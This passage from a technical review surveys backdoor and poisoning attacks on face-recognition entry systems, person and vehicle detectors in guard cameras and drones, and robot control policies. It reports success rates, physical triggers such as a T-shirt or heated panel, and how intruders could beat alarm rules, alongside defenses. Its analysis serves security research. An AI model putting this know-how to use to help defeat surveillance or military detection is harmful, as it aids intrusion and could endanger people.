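Le Roux and colleagues did not calculate a survival rate for this attack. In their figures for backdoored antispoofing models, two different people with the trigger must still match, which explains the 1.2% for the small patch. The patch got 43% of the fakes past antispoofing, but the untampered embedding model could still tell the people apart. The share of fakes accepted as live is more relevant to an attacker with a photograph of an employee. It was 87% with the glasses and 98% with the whole-face pattern, but both triggers cover features that the embedding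 model needs to recognize the employee, so the chance of getting in would be lower.

One trigger pattern, which the researchers had tuned to the antispoofing model, fooled the model every time when it was tested alone, but only 7% of the time in the system, where detection and alignment came first. The researchers think alignment damaged the pattern.

Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, poisoned antispoofing models in a way that is harder to see. They hid the features of one fake, a picture of a face on a screen, in training pictures of live people. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, and their labels were still correct. A model trained on them could learn to accept that fake as live.

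On one collection of videos, the attack succeeded every time against two antispoofing models, but only after the researchers had altered 50% to 60% of the live training pictures. One model's average error on ordinary pictures also rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a careful buyer might notice, while the other's fell slightly. On a second collection, the attack reached only a 43% success rate, with 80% of the pictures altered.

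Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat. It might be if the company that supplies the training pictures is dishonest, but an outsider who slips in a few files could not alter half of a collection. The researchers worked entirely in software, and their trigger was one particular image chosen before training. To open a door with it, the attacker would need the person in that image to be enrolled in the door's system later.

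### Tests with paper and a sticky note

Le Roux and colleagues tried some of their attacks in front of a webcam. They printed the pattern that makes the detector report a face, and the system reliably detected it. When the insider and the intruder both used the printed pattern, the survival rate was above 95%, higher than in the digital tests. But the insider would have to enroll a sheet of paper in place of a face, which would be hard to do with anybody watching.

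The backdoor that shifted the landmarks, which had produced the 93.4% figure, did not transfer well. The detector kept switching between the right and wrong landmarks, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate.

For the embedding model, Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note that people held up to the camera. They trained the backdoor on digital copies of the note, then photographed ten people with the real one on nine occasions over two days. When both pictures came from the same day, the survival rate was about 70%, compared with 20% for the digital patch, perhaps because a real object looks less fake than a pasted square. When the pictures came from different days, the rate fell to about 20%, which the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting.

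The lower figure matters more for a building, because an insider would usually enroll well before the intruder arrives. Three attempts would raise the chance to about half if they were independent, but all three would share the same lighting, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The attack also failed when a hand covered too much of the note or when somebody had drawn on it. The test was small, covering only ten people and two days, and an entrance with constant indoor light might be easier to attack than the researchers' setup.

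### What the backdoor adds

In the last row of the table, no model has a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt the enrollment attack of Chen, Shen and colleagues with a mask pattern. Its survival rate was 23.6%, slightly higher than the 19.8% for the backdoored embedding model with a small patch, and ranged from 22% to 26% across all 20 systems. They then used a similar pattern as the trigger for a backdoored embedding model and got 19.7%, so adding the backdoor did not improve the attack.

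The results for the whole-face pattern are similar. An untampered embedding model in the table's system matched 89.6% of the pairs with this pattern, and a backdoored one matched 95.3%. (The first figure comes from fakes and the second from live faces, so the comparison is rough.) With the same detector and antispoofing design, the backdoor added less than six percentage points on two of the five embedding models and about 30 on the other three. Much of the attack's success comes from hiding what makes each face different, which also works on an untampered model.

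With a small patch of this sort, however, an untampered embedding model matched only 2.9% of the pairs, while the backdoored one matched 97.8%. The backdoor therefore mostly gives the attacker more freedom in choosing the trigger. A small patch or a piece of stationery can be enough, whereas an attacker without a backdoor needs a large, conspicuous object that covers the important parts of the face.

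This freedom requires the attacker to reach a supplier's training data and also recruit an insider. The enrollment attack needs only the insider, and it has better evidence from real products. In physical tests by Chen, Shen and colleagues, five people enrolled with printed objects and five others tried to enter as them. The success rate ranged from 8% to 96% on the five commercial services and from 20% to 100% on the three devices with antispoofing. When the intruders also wore ordinary face masks, which the devices claimed to support, all 25 attempts succeeded on every device. The mask hid most of the face that was still visible, leaving little except the trigger for the system to compare.

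An attacker with an insider in one building would therefore have little reason to use a backdoor, unless somebody supervises enrollment closely enough to notice a large object on a face. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who can poison a model that many customers will use, since the same trigger could then work wherever an insider can enroll. A backdoor in the antispoofing model also makes sense, because the attacker might then be able to use a photograph of an employee instead of an insider.

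### Advice for suppliers and operators

Le Roux and colleagues found a way to keep the backdoor out of an embedding model during training. The false identity that carries the trigger is easier to learn than a real person, so the model's accuracy on it rises unusually fast. Early in training, their defense removes the ten identities, out of thousands, that the model learns fastest. About nine of these are innocent, but removing them did not noticeably hurt the finished model. In all five designs, the attack's success rate dropped to zero early in training.

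The method helps only an honest developer whose training data has been poisoned, because a dishonest supplier would not use it and a customer who receives a finished model cannot. It also relies on a difference in speed that the researchers saw when they trained models from scratch, but they made the backdoored embedding models in their main tests by retraining clean ones.

They also advise developers to train on many identities and to limit the number of pictures of each, because their attack worked almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.05% but failed at 0.01%. In a training set of a million pictures, those rates would be 500 and 100 poisoned pictures, so a limit of 100 per identity could stop an attack that relies on a single false identity. They explain the failure by the fact that models train on pictures in batches. When most batches contain no poisoned picture, the model forgets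 the trigger before the next one appears.

If that explanation is right, the share of poisoned data matters here, whereas the number of poisoned documents seemed to matter more in the language models. The experiment cannot confirm this because it used one training set, so the number and the share changed together.

An operator can check a finished system by running a second embedding model alongside the first and looking for disagreement. Le Roux and colleagues expect this could catch the attacks that involve an insider, but they did not test it. The check requires at least one model that is known to be clean, and many operators have no way of knowing whether a model is clean.

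Operators have more control over enrollment. Chen, Shen and colleagues recommend that systems check for a live face and for patches when people enroll, and ask visitors to remove face masks at the door. They also recommend a second proof of identity, such as a PIN. An insider could pass on a PIN along with the trigger, so a PIN would help more against an intruder who has only a photograph. Le Roux and colleagues suggest searching the stored embeddings for poisoned ones, but they leave the method to future research. Such a search could expose the insider's enrollment even if nobody had found the backdoor in the model.

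## Face and camera models altered after training

An attacker can also backdoor a model that an honest team trained on clean data. With access to the finished file, the attacker can edit the model's weights or add steps to its calculations. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the model unchanged and gradually alter the stored faces it compares visitors with. Inspecting the training data would reveal none of these attacks.

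### Weight edits aimed at chosen people

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir edited only the last layer of a finished face-recognition model. They did no training and needed only the model and some pictures of the people it was supposed to misrecognize. The edited model then misrecognized those people in ordinary photographs. The researchers say their backdoor has no trigger, but one could equally call the chosen person's face the trigger, as in the master-key attack of Guo and colleagues.

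Each person's embeddings normally form a cluster, well away from other people's clusters. One kind of edit scatters a cluster by erasing what the person's embeddings have in common. This leaves mainly the differences between individual pictures, so two pictures of the same person no longer match. The other kind merges two clusters by erasing what distinguishes the two people. Everyone else's clusters barely change, because the embeddings have 512 dimensions and each edit removes very little information.

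The table shows the share of picture pairs that the edited model got wrong in the intended way. Before editing, the model was 99.35% accurate on a standard face dataset.

| Edit | Success on the chosen people | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| One random person scattered | 97.4% | 99.32% |
| Two random people merged | 94.8% | 99.30% |
| Ten celebrities scattered in one model | 96.4% to 97.8% | 98.87% |
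| Four celebrity pairs merged in one model | 97.9% to 99.1% | 98.98% |

The merged people did not have to look alike. When the researchers merged only Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the model matched them 98.5% of the time. Merging succeeded less often, on 77% of pairs, with a harder dataset in which different people look similar and the model needs a stricter threshold for a match. The rate was 68% for a version of the model trained on other data. A stricter threshold would therefore give an operator some protection, but it would also turn away more genuine employees.

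At a door, scattering would only lock somebody out, so it would be more useful to a person avoiding cameras that search for faces on a watchlist. Merging could let an intruder in as a particular employee without an insider's help, because the employee enrolls normally and knows nothing about the attack. The intruder should also pass antispoofing checks, since the camera sees their own live face.

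However, the attacker must choose both people in advance and get the edited model into the building where the employee works. The edit would be useless at other companies' doors. Zehavi and colleagues tested it only in software, with photographs, and not on a complete entry system.

### A person detector with extra steps

A model file can also describe the model's structure, meaning which calculations to perform and in what order. The customer described by Gu and colleagues would have noticed extra parts in the structure, but one who downloads the structure with the weights may never look at it.

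HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI, announced an attack of this kind, called ShadowLogic, in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024). The company's technical report describes adding steps to the stored structure of YOLO, a widely used object detector. When YOLO detected both a person and a cup, the added steps removed the person from the results.

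The company showed the backdoor working on live video, with a real cup as the trigger. It says that the detector otherwise performed as well as before, but it gives no success rate or number of trials. The demonstration is good evidence that such a change is possible, but little evidence of how reliably the backdoor works at different distances or in poor light. A cup would also be too common in an office to be a good trigger.

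Further training does not remove a change like this because training only adjusts weights, and the added steps have none. Clean training pictures also rarely activate the backdoor, so it causes few errors for the training to correct. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that if the backdoor often activates by accident during training, the ordinary weights around it can learn to cancel its effect.

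In their hardest test, the researchers put a backdoor in a network's structure, replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network from scratch on clean pictures of 12 celebrities. When they digitally added the trigger, the model identified every face as Will Smith, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The same retraining completely removed backdoors stored in the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a similar experiment on a large image collection, in which a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after retraining and a weight-based one worked less than 2% of the time.

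Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tested the milder case of a customer adapting a finished model. They trained models on German traffic signs and then on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly during the second round of training, but one made by editing weights directly disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian images. Zehavi and colleagues edited weights differently, but retraining the layer they changed might remove their backdoor too.

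In *Persistent Backdoors*, written for HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) made the same comparison with a small model that decides whether a security camera's picture contains a person. The structural backdoor hid the person in every triggered picture, before and after further training on clean data. A backdoor trained into the weights hid the person in 74% of triggered pictures before the further training and 36% after, the same rate at which the untampered model missed people in those pictures. However, the comparison makes the structural attack look stronger than it should, because the trained backdoor was weak to begin with and had lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 77% to 67%. Gu and colleagues' trained backdoor barely affected clean accuracy and partly survived retraining.

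Structural backdoors also have weaknesses. Bober-Irizar and colleagues could make their model fail but could not choose its wrong answer, because they fixed the structure before the final weights existed. An attacker who alters a finished model, as HiddenLayer did, can choose which wrong answer it gives.

Anyone who examines the model's structure can also see the extra parts. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any model with an unexplained direct connection from input to output, and HiddenLayer says its scanner detects the company's own backdoors. An operator could also compare the structure with the published design. This is much easier than finding a backdoor among millions of weights, although an unusually complicated design would be harder to check.

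### Stored faces that drift

People grow beards, change glasses and get older, so some systems update the stored face after a successful match. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how an attacker could misuse these updates. The attacker approaches the camera in glasses with a specially designed pattern, which makes the attacker's face resemble the victim's just enough for the system to accept it. The system then adds the picture to the victim's stored ones. This makes it slightly more likely to accept the attacker's own features, so the next pair of glasses doesn't need to change the attacker's appearance as much. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without any glasses. It also still accepts the victim, who therefore has no reason to report a problem.

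The speed of the drift depends on how the system compares faces. Suppose that it stores ten pictures of the victim and compares visitors with the average embedding $c$. After it accepts a new picture with embedding $u$, the average becomes

$$c' = c + \frac{u - c}{11}$$

so one picture moves the average only an eleventh of the way towards $u$. A system that compares visitors with the closest stored picture is much easier to attack, because a single accepted picture that resembles the attacker may be enough.

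Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, using three face models and ten stored pictures of each victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures showing the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range across the three models.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
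|---|---|---|---|
| With the average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the average, recent pictures count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the closest picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With the closest picture, recent ones count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |

These figures apply to an attacker who has a copy of the face model and knows how the system compares and updates faces. When the researchers designed the glasses on one model and attacked another, the success rate after ten attempts was only 5% to 30%. The attacker also needs a photograph of the victim, repeated access to the camera and new glasses for each step. A rejection could attract attention or make the system ask for a PIN.

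The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so they did not test whether real glasses would control the embedding precisely enough or whether antispoofing would reject them. Their examples of self-updating systems are mostly phones and computers. An entry terminal that never updates its stored faces is immune to this attack.

Their countermeasure relies on the fact that malicious updates all push the stored face towards the same person. For two successive new pictures with embeddings $u_1$ and $u_2$, the system calculates

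$$\cos(u_1 - c,\; u_2 - c)$$

If the value is high, both pictures differ from the stored average in the same way, and the system removes them. In the simulations, this caught more than 99% of attacks by the second malicious picture, at which point the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time.

The check's main drawback is that it can flag honest changes, because these can also go in one direction. The researchers set the cutoff so that the check missed malicious updates as often as it flagged honest ones, 5% to 8% of the time depending on the model. For people who had started wearing glasses or sunglasses, the error rate was 11% to 15%. A false alarm doesn't lock the person out, but it blocks the update, so their stored face may become outdated. The check also needs two updates to compare, so it would probably protect less well where one malicious picture is often enough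 for an attack. Asking for a PIN before every update, as Windows Hello does, avoids this problem but is less convenient.

### Ordinary flaws in entry terminals

Attackers also have much simpler options. In *All Access*, the security company Trend Micro reports getting past the security of all four face-recognition entry devices it tested. One device opened the door when shown a still picture of a face, so an intruder would not need a backdoor in its antispoofing model. Other weaknesses could let an attacker add users, become an administrator or open doors remotely.

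In 2024, the security company Kaspersky published tests of a ZKTeco terminal that recognizes faces and also accepts passwords, passes and QR codes. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal* lists 24 flaws. The terminal accepted a specially made QR code as if it belonged to a valid user, and its management connection had no password by default. Kaspersky says that such readers are used in places ranging from offices and hospitals to nuclear plants, and that it told the manufacturer about the flaws before publishing.

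Other manufacturers have had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaw Found in Biometric ID Devices* describes 11 IDEMIA devices through which an attacker could unlock a door remotely without logging in. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that anyone with network access could add, change or delete users on several Hanvon face-recognition terminals without a password.

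None of these attacks requires knowledge of neural networks, and all of them affected products on sale. The problem seems to extend beyond face terminals. *More security professionals say access controllers lack cybersecurity features* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that 32% of security professionals surveyed by the manufacturer Mercury Security said this about access controllers, the units that operate the locks.

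### When tampering with the model is worth the trouble

An attacker who can replace the model on a terminal can probably also add a user, which is quicker and more reliable. Tampering with the model therefore makes more sense for someone who can reach a supplier's model but not the building's network. That attacker could instead hide conventional malicious code in the supplier's software, but a code review might find the code and would miss edited weights.

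Merging two faces would also leave fewer traces than adding a user, which puts an extra name on a list that somebody may check. A merge leaves the list unchanged, and the log records the entry under a real employee's name, although investigators might notice if that employee was on holiday at the time.

Some of the attacks in this section are meant to hide an intruder rather than open a door. Scattering the intruder's embeddings or altering a person detector might hide the intruder from security cameras elsewhere in the building, which the flaws in a terminal would not do. This would work only if the cameras used the tampered model.

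Standard security measures can also fix the ordinary flaws. Trend Micro's *No Entry* advises companies to install security updates, secure communications and make sure nobody can reach a device's ports. Correctly configured encryption removes the IDEMIA flaw, and a software update reportedly fixed Hanvon's. These measures would leave a tampered model in place unless an update happened to replace it, so tampering is most useful to an attacker when a building has already fixed the flaws that are easier to exploit.

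## Detectors that miss or mislabel people and vehicles

A door camera has to identify people, but a camera over a fence or car park usually only has to detect that a person or vehicle is there, which it does with an object detector. A drone that searches for people or vehicles by camera also needs one. Developers can build security cameras and drones from the same public models, so one backdoored detector could end up in both.

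IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the TrojAI program, gives a hypothetical military example. A model classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians based on whether they wear fatigues, and an attacker has trained it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Soldiers would already be wearing the trigger, so the attacker would not have to place one in front of the camera. But like any trigger, the patch would have to be rare in the buyer's test pictures.

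IARPA's model only has to label people. A drone's detector has to find them first, which gives a backdoor more ways to interfere.

### Four effects on a detector

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four effects a backdoor can have on an object detector. The trigger can make the detector invent an object, mislabel one object, mislabel every object in the picture, or miss an object.

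A detector gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To check that a box is in the right place, researchers compare it with a box that a person drew around the real object:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

Chan and colleagues counted a box only if its overlap and confidence were both above 0.5. The attack success rate for invented objects is the share of triggers that the detector reports as the attacker's chosen object. For both kinds of mislabeling, it is the share of objects that the detector gives the attacker's label. For vanishing, it is the share of triggered objects that lose their box, including those whose confidence falls below 0.5.

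The table shows what each effect could mean in practice. The success rates are for two detectors that the researchers trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, after poisoning 10% to 30% of them. The last column gives the rates after the researchers retrained the detectors on clean photographs from another collection, as a customer might.

| Effect | Guard camera | Drone | Success | After retraining |
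|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an object | Raises false alarms until guards ignore it | Reports a vehicle on empty ground | 95–96% | 92–94% |
| Mislabels one object | Records an intruder as a dog | Reports a soldier as a civilian, or the reverse | 59–63% | 18% |
| Mislabels all objects | Records everyone in view as something harmless | Reports a whole convoy as civilian cars | 47–49% | 14–15% |
| Makes an object vanish | Raises no alarm for an intruder | Passes over a vehicle without reporting it | 57–80% | 51–63% |

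Making a detector report an object that isn't there is the easiest attack, because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like. To make it miss a person, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture that suggests a person. Untampered detectors missed fewer than 5% of the people with triggers on them, so the trigger does not work by covering the person up. Lowering the confidence threshold would help an operator little, because the missed people had an average score below 0.22.

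Mislabeling mostly disappeared after retraining. Chan and colleagues think this is because the two collections define some objects differently. For example, only one counts computer monitors as televisions.

In these tests the attacker's label was always "person", so the mislabeling attacks turned other objects into people, the reverse of what IARPA's soldier example requires. When the researchers used "sheep" instead, mislabeling individual objects, including people, as sheep worked 85% of the time on a smaller collection of pictures. Making sheep vanish worked only 37% of the time, apparently because the training pictures contained few sheep. An attacker trying to hide a rare type of military vehicle might have the same problem.

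### Two labels for one object

Chan and colleagues tested their attacks only in software, and their way of counting can overstate an attack's success because a detector may draw two boxes around the same object, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues repeated the mislabeling attack on three detectors in *BadDet+* (2026). The detectors gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered objects, but they also gave the correct label to 45% to 76% of them.

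An alarm that responds to any box labeled "person" would still have sounded in those cases. If a drone's detector labeled one person as both a soldier and a civilian, the drone's response would depend on how the rest of its software handled the conflict, and the attacker might not know how it does that.

Dunnett and colleagues then designed an attack that penalizes the detector during training for reporting the correct label. The detector still reported the correct label for at most 3.2% of triggered objects. The attacker must control the training, as a dishonest contractor could.

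They also tested the detectors on pictures of real road signs with a physical trigger attached. Their own attack made the detectors miss 60% to 85% of the signs, depending on the detector, compared with 93% to 98% when they added the trigger digitally. Attacks that only poisoned the training data made the detectors miss between 0.5% and 70% of the real signs. Poisoning more of the data did not make these attacks reliable, so an outsider who can only slip pictures into the training data is much less likely to succeed than the contractor.

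### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Clothing is a convenient trigger for an intruder, and the best-known test of it had very high success rates. For *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50. They trained detectors to ignore anyone wearing it by using about 500 photographs of volunteers, roughly 3% of the training data, with boxes drawn around everybody except the wearer. They also tried a hat, but preferred the shirt because a guard may ask someone to take off a hat but rarely a shirt.

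They filmed 17 short videos with a phone in places including a meeting room, a corridor, the entrance to an underground car park and a crowded basketball court. The people wearing the shirt were not in the training photographs. Across three detectors, the attack's average success rate in each setting was at least 90% and often 100%, at distances of up to 10 meters. The detectors still found bystanders, including people in the same shirt in other colors. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was as good as before.

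In one video the wearer walked away from the camera, which hid the bear, and the detectors detected the wearer as usual. A second camera facing the other way might therefore be enough to defeat this trigger.

A fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, was much harder to attack. It first picks out regions that might contain an object and then decides what each one contains. Poisoned data alone gave an average success rate of 14%. Ma and colleagues explain that the rate was low because this detector learns from a random sample of the background, which seldom includes the unmarked person. When they also changed the training procedure, the rate rose to 94%.

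This seems to conflict with the results of Chan and colleagues, who made the same type of detector miss people 67% to 80% of the time with poisoned data alone. But they poisoned 20% of the pictures, far more than Ma and colleagues did, and pasted in the same small pattern each time. Dunnett and colleagues also found that poisoned data worked poorly on this detector, especially with real signs.

The T-shirt backdoor partly survives when a customer adapts the model. Ma and colleagues retrained one backdoored detector to recognize two more kinds of object, and the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. In later work, *TransCAB* (2022) planted a T-shirt backdoor using pictures whose boxes look correct to a human checker. The original poisoned pictures would be easier to catch, because each contains a clearly visible person with no box.

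### Distance, angle and light

Other researchers have had less success with printed clothing. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) used a picture of a face on a T-shirt as the trigger. They assumed the attacker controls the training, and prepared the detector for triggers of different sizes and for visual disturbances that make a trigger hard to recognize.

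They first tested it on computer-generated people in a virtual world, where they could change one condition at a time. The table compares their detector with one that had an ordinary backdoor. Each figure seems to come from only 24 pictures, so small differences mean little.

| Condition | Ordinary backdoor | Robust backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 meters away | 92% | 100% |
| 7 meters away | 17% | 83% |
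| 12 meters away | 13% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 100% |
| Turned 30 degrees | 21% | 75% |
| Turned 60 degrees | 4% | 29% |
| Very dim light | 4% | 88% |
| Medium light | 79% | 96% |
| Very bright light | 8% | 58% |

The trigger covers fewer pixels at a distance, looks distorted when the person turns, and washes out in strong light. The special training helped most with distance and dim light, and much less once the person had turned 60 degrees, when little of the printed face was visible.

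Qian and colleagues then printed a T-shirt and filmed nine videos in a corridor and on a roof. The robust backdoor hid the wearer in 36% to 78% of frames, and the ordinary one in 3% to 22%. An untampered detector missed the wearer in up to 5% of frames. The three videos in the rain had some of the highest success rates, but the wearer's distance and angle also varied between videos, so the results do not show that rain helps the attack.

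These rates are far below those for the bear T-shirt. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on photographs of people wearing the actual shirt, in places like those in the test videos, whereas Qian and colleagues pasted their trigger into existing pictures. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues concluded from tests on road signs and vehicles that pasted triggers do not produce effective attacks on detectors in real scenes, although they do on models that label a whole picture (*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, 2024). The finding about whole-picture models fits the result of Wenger and colleagues, whose face-recognition models, trained on digital sunglasses, also responded to real ones.

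Doan and colleagues developed MORPHING to solve this problem and describe it as remarkably successful. Dunnett and colleagues later tested a version of it on the same pictures of road signs and got weaker results. With triggers in fixed positions, the attack made detectors mislabel 42% to 77% of the signs and miss 8% to 55%. Dunnett and colleagues had adapted the attack that makes detectors miss signs to their own setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

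A real object can work better as a backdoor trigger than a printed pattern. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes a backdoor that can make a detector report many false objects or miss real ones across the whole scene. In tests filmed from 1 to 5 meters away and from a wide range of angles, a fixed printed pattern worked poorly as a trigger. Training the detector on varied pictures of basketballs instead let a real basketball activate the backdoor at most distances and angles.

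Among more recent attacks, *DETOUR* (2026) aims for a printable trigger that works at different positions, sizes and viewing angles. *Phantom* uses an interaction between objects as the trigger, and its tests included physical scenes. This kind of trigger might be harder for a guard to spot than a strange pattern, because each object could look ordinary by itself.

A backdoor that works well in software tests can still be useless to an intruder. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) reports success rates of 87% to 99.9% for triggers that a person can hardly see. These triggers are tiny changes to an image's pixels, so the attacker would have to edit the camera's video before it reached the detector. An attacker who could do that could remove the intruder from the video without a backdoor.

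### From missed frames to missed alarms

A success rate for single frames is different from the chance of getting past an alarm. Suppose that a backdoored detector misses an intruder in 95% of frames, that each frame is independent of the others, and that the intruder is in view for 100 frames. An alarm that needs only one detection sounds with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The backdoor works in 95% of frames, and yet the intruder gets caught 99.4% of the time. Now suppose that the alarm needs three detections in a row. A run of three can start at any of 98 frames, and each has a probability of $0.05^3$ of starting one, so the chance of an alarm is roughly

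$$98 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. Operators have a good reason to use the stricter rule, because it prevents false alarms from single bad frames. It also costs them almost nothing with an untampered detector. One that found the intruder in 95% of frames would be practically certain to produce three detections in a row.

However, the strict rule requires a very effective backdoor. If the detector missed the intruder in 78% of frames, the highest rate in Qian and colleagues' videos, this alarm would still sound more than half the time.

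Real frames are not independent. The phone in the bear T-shirt tests recorded 60 frames a second, so the wearer's distance, angle and lighting would hardly change over 100 frames, which lasted less than two seconds. In the extreme case, all 100 frames would give the same result, and both alarms would sound 5% of the time. The one-detection alarm would then be far less reliable than calculated, and the stricter alarm somewhat more reliable.

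In many of the videos, the detector missed the wearer in every frame, sometimes for up to 14 seconds. In one outdoor video, the attack succeeded against one detector in 96.9% of frames, so the detector found the wearer in about 26 of 840. If those frames were grouped together, perhaps because the wearer turned, they would set off either alarm. An intruder's chances therefore depend heavily on whether the trigger stays in view for the whole approach.

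A drone's software might instead track a vehicle across frames and use the label it receives most often. This corrects occasional mistakes, but if a backdoor caused the same wrong label in most frames, the software would choose that label. The trigger might work in only part of the video, though, because a moving drone films the vehicle from changing angles.

### Seen from above

Doan and colleagues tested this by flying a real drone about 20 meters above moving cars with stickers on their roofs. In their demonstration, a backdoored detector labels the cars as motorcycles. Their recordings total 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames, but these include road signs filmed from a car. Only road signs vanish in the demonstrations, so the drone test is evidence that a backdoor can make a detector mislabel a vehicle, but not that it can hide one.

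A drone can see a sticker on a roof well because the sticker lies flat and faces the camera. IARPA's patch would be much harder to recognize. If a drone's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 40 meters of ground, each pixel covers about 2 centimeters. A patch 8 centimeters wide would then be about four pixels wide, or fewer if it is on a sleeve and the camera looks straight down. From ten times the height with the same lens, it would be less than one pixel wide. A zoom lens could make up for the height but would show less ground at a time.

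The tests also used ordinary cars, whereas a military vehicle might be under camouflage or partly hidden by trees. Mud or a net could cover a trigger on its roof. For the attack to work, the detector would also need to have learned the trigger on military vehicles, and pictures of those may be harder to obtain than pictures of cars.

Most backdoor research on satellite and aerial images has studied tasks other than detecting people and vehicles. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) attacked models that name the type of scene in an image or assign every pixel to a category, such as a type of land cover. They blended an almost invisible trigger into the whole of each image file, and the backdoored models then gave wrong answers at a high rate. An attacker could use this method only by altering the images between the camera and the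 model, since nobody could lay such a pattern over a landscape.

Even for attacks without a backdoor, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detection relatively underexplored. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that many methods for finding backdoors assume one label per picture, so anyone inspecting a drone's detector would also have fewer tools.

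### Heat, lasers and radar

Guard cameras and drones often use thermal imaging at night, which records heat instead of color. A trigger that stands out only by its color, such as a printed bear, would probably not show up. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) used an electrically heated panel as the trigger and planted the backdoor with poisoned data alone. They tested it in a parking lot and at a traffic intersection, with a thermal camera on a moving vehicle or beside the road. The attack made the detector miss or mislabel cars with an average success rate of more than 96%.

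Yin and colleagues could switch the backdoor on and off by changing the panel's temperature. In another version, the panel affected every car within a distance set by its temperature. An attacker could therefore protect several vehicles with one trigger, without attaching anything to them. But the researchers filmed only civilian cars, from ground level. A thermal camera on a drone would view the panel from above and farther away, and a hot object might attract an operator's attention.

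Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues found that lidar triggers designed on a computer often fail in the real world because their designers ignore how different materials reflect the laser.

Radar might present a similar difficulty, since its images also depend on how surfaces reflect a signal. Dräger and colleagues cited only adversarial examples in their review of earlier attacks on radar images. None of the physical tests described here used radar, so they do not show whether an object on the ground could activate a backdoor in a radar-based detector.

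## Drones and robots misdirected through learned control

A backdoored detector gives a drone false information about what is below it, but other software still controls where it flies. In some robots and drones, that software is also a learned model, called a policy. It turns sensor data into the robot's next action, such as a speed and a turning rate. A backdoor in a policy could stop the robot from finishing its task or send it somewhere its operator didn't intend.

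### From sensor readings to actions

A policy $\pi$ works in a loop. Many times a second, it receives an observation $o_t$, which may include a camera picture, distances to nearby objects and the robot's own position, and it outputs an action:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

The robot carries out the action, which changes what it senses next, and the loop starts again.

Developers mostly train policies in one of two ways. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training reinforces those that lead to a high score, or reward. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of an insider who changes the rewards used to train a driving policy. The policy then learns to ignore stop signs whenever a certain sticker is nearby.

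When a classifier makes a mistake, the result is one wrong label. A policy's mistake also changes the situation in which it makes its next decision, so errors can build up. Suppose that a trigger makes a drone fly 5 degrees off course at 10 meters per second. After $T$ seconds, its sideways error in meters is

$$10\,T \sin 5^\circ \approx 0.87\,T$$

The error grows from less than 2 meters after two seconds to 87 meters after 100 seconds. A drone might pass over a trigger on the ground in two seconds, and a policy steering toward a fixed destination would then correct the drone's course. Such a small deviation would do serious harm only if it lasted, either because the trigger stayed in view or because the policy had memory and kept steering off course after the trigger was gone. A sharp turn next to a building could cause a crash much sooner.

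Bad actions are also harder to recognize than wrong labels, because several actions may be reasonable at any moment, while a picture of a truck has only one correct label. A sudden left turn, for example, could be a sensible way around an obstacle.

*UNIDOOR* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that force single actions from those that switch the robot to a different policy. An attacker who only wants a drone to fail needs little control over it, because a drone can fail in many ways. Steering it to a chosen place requires a long series of actions that account for wind and obstacles.

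A trigger can be a pattern of movement rather than an object. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), which studied contests between two policies, a series of moves by the opponent triggered the backdoor. The backdoored policy then played to lose as quickly as possible. In principle, another aircraft's movements could activate a backdoor in a drone.

### A wheeled robot and a patch on the floor

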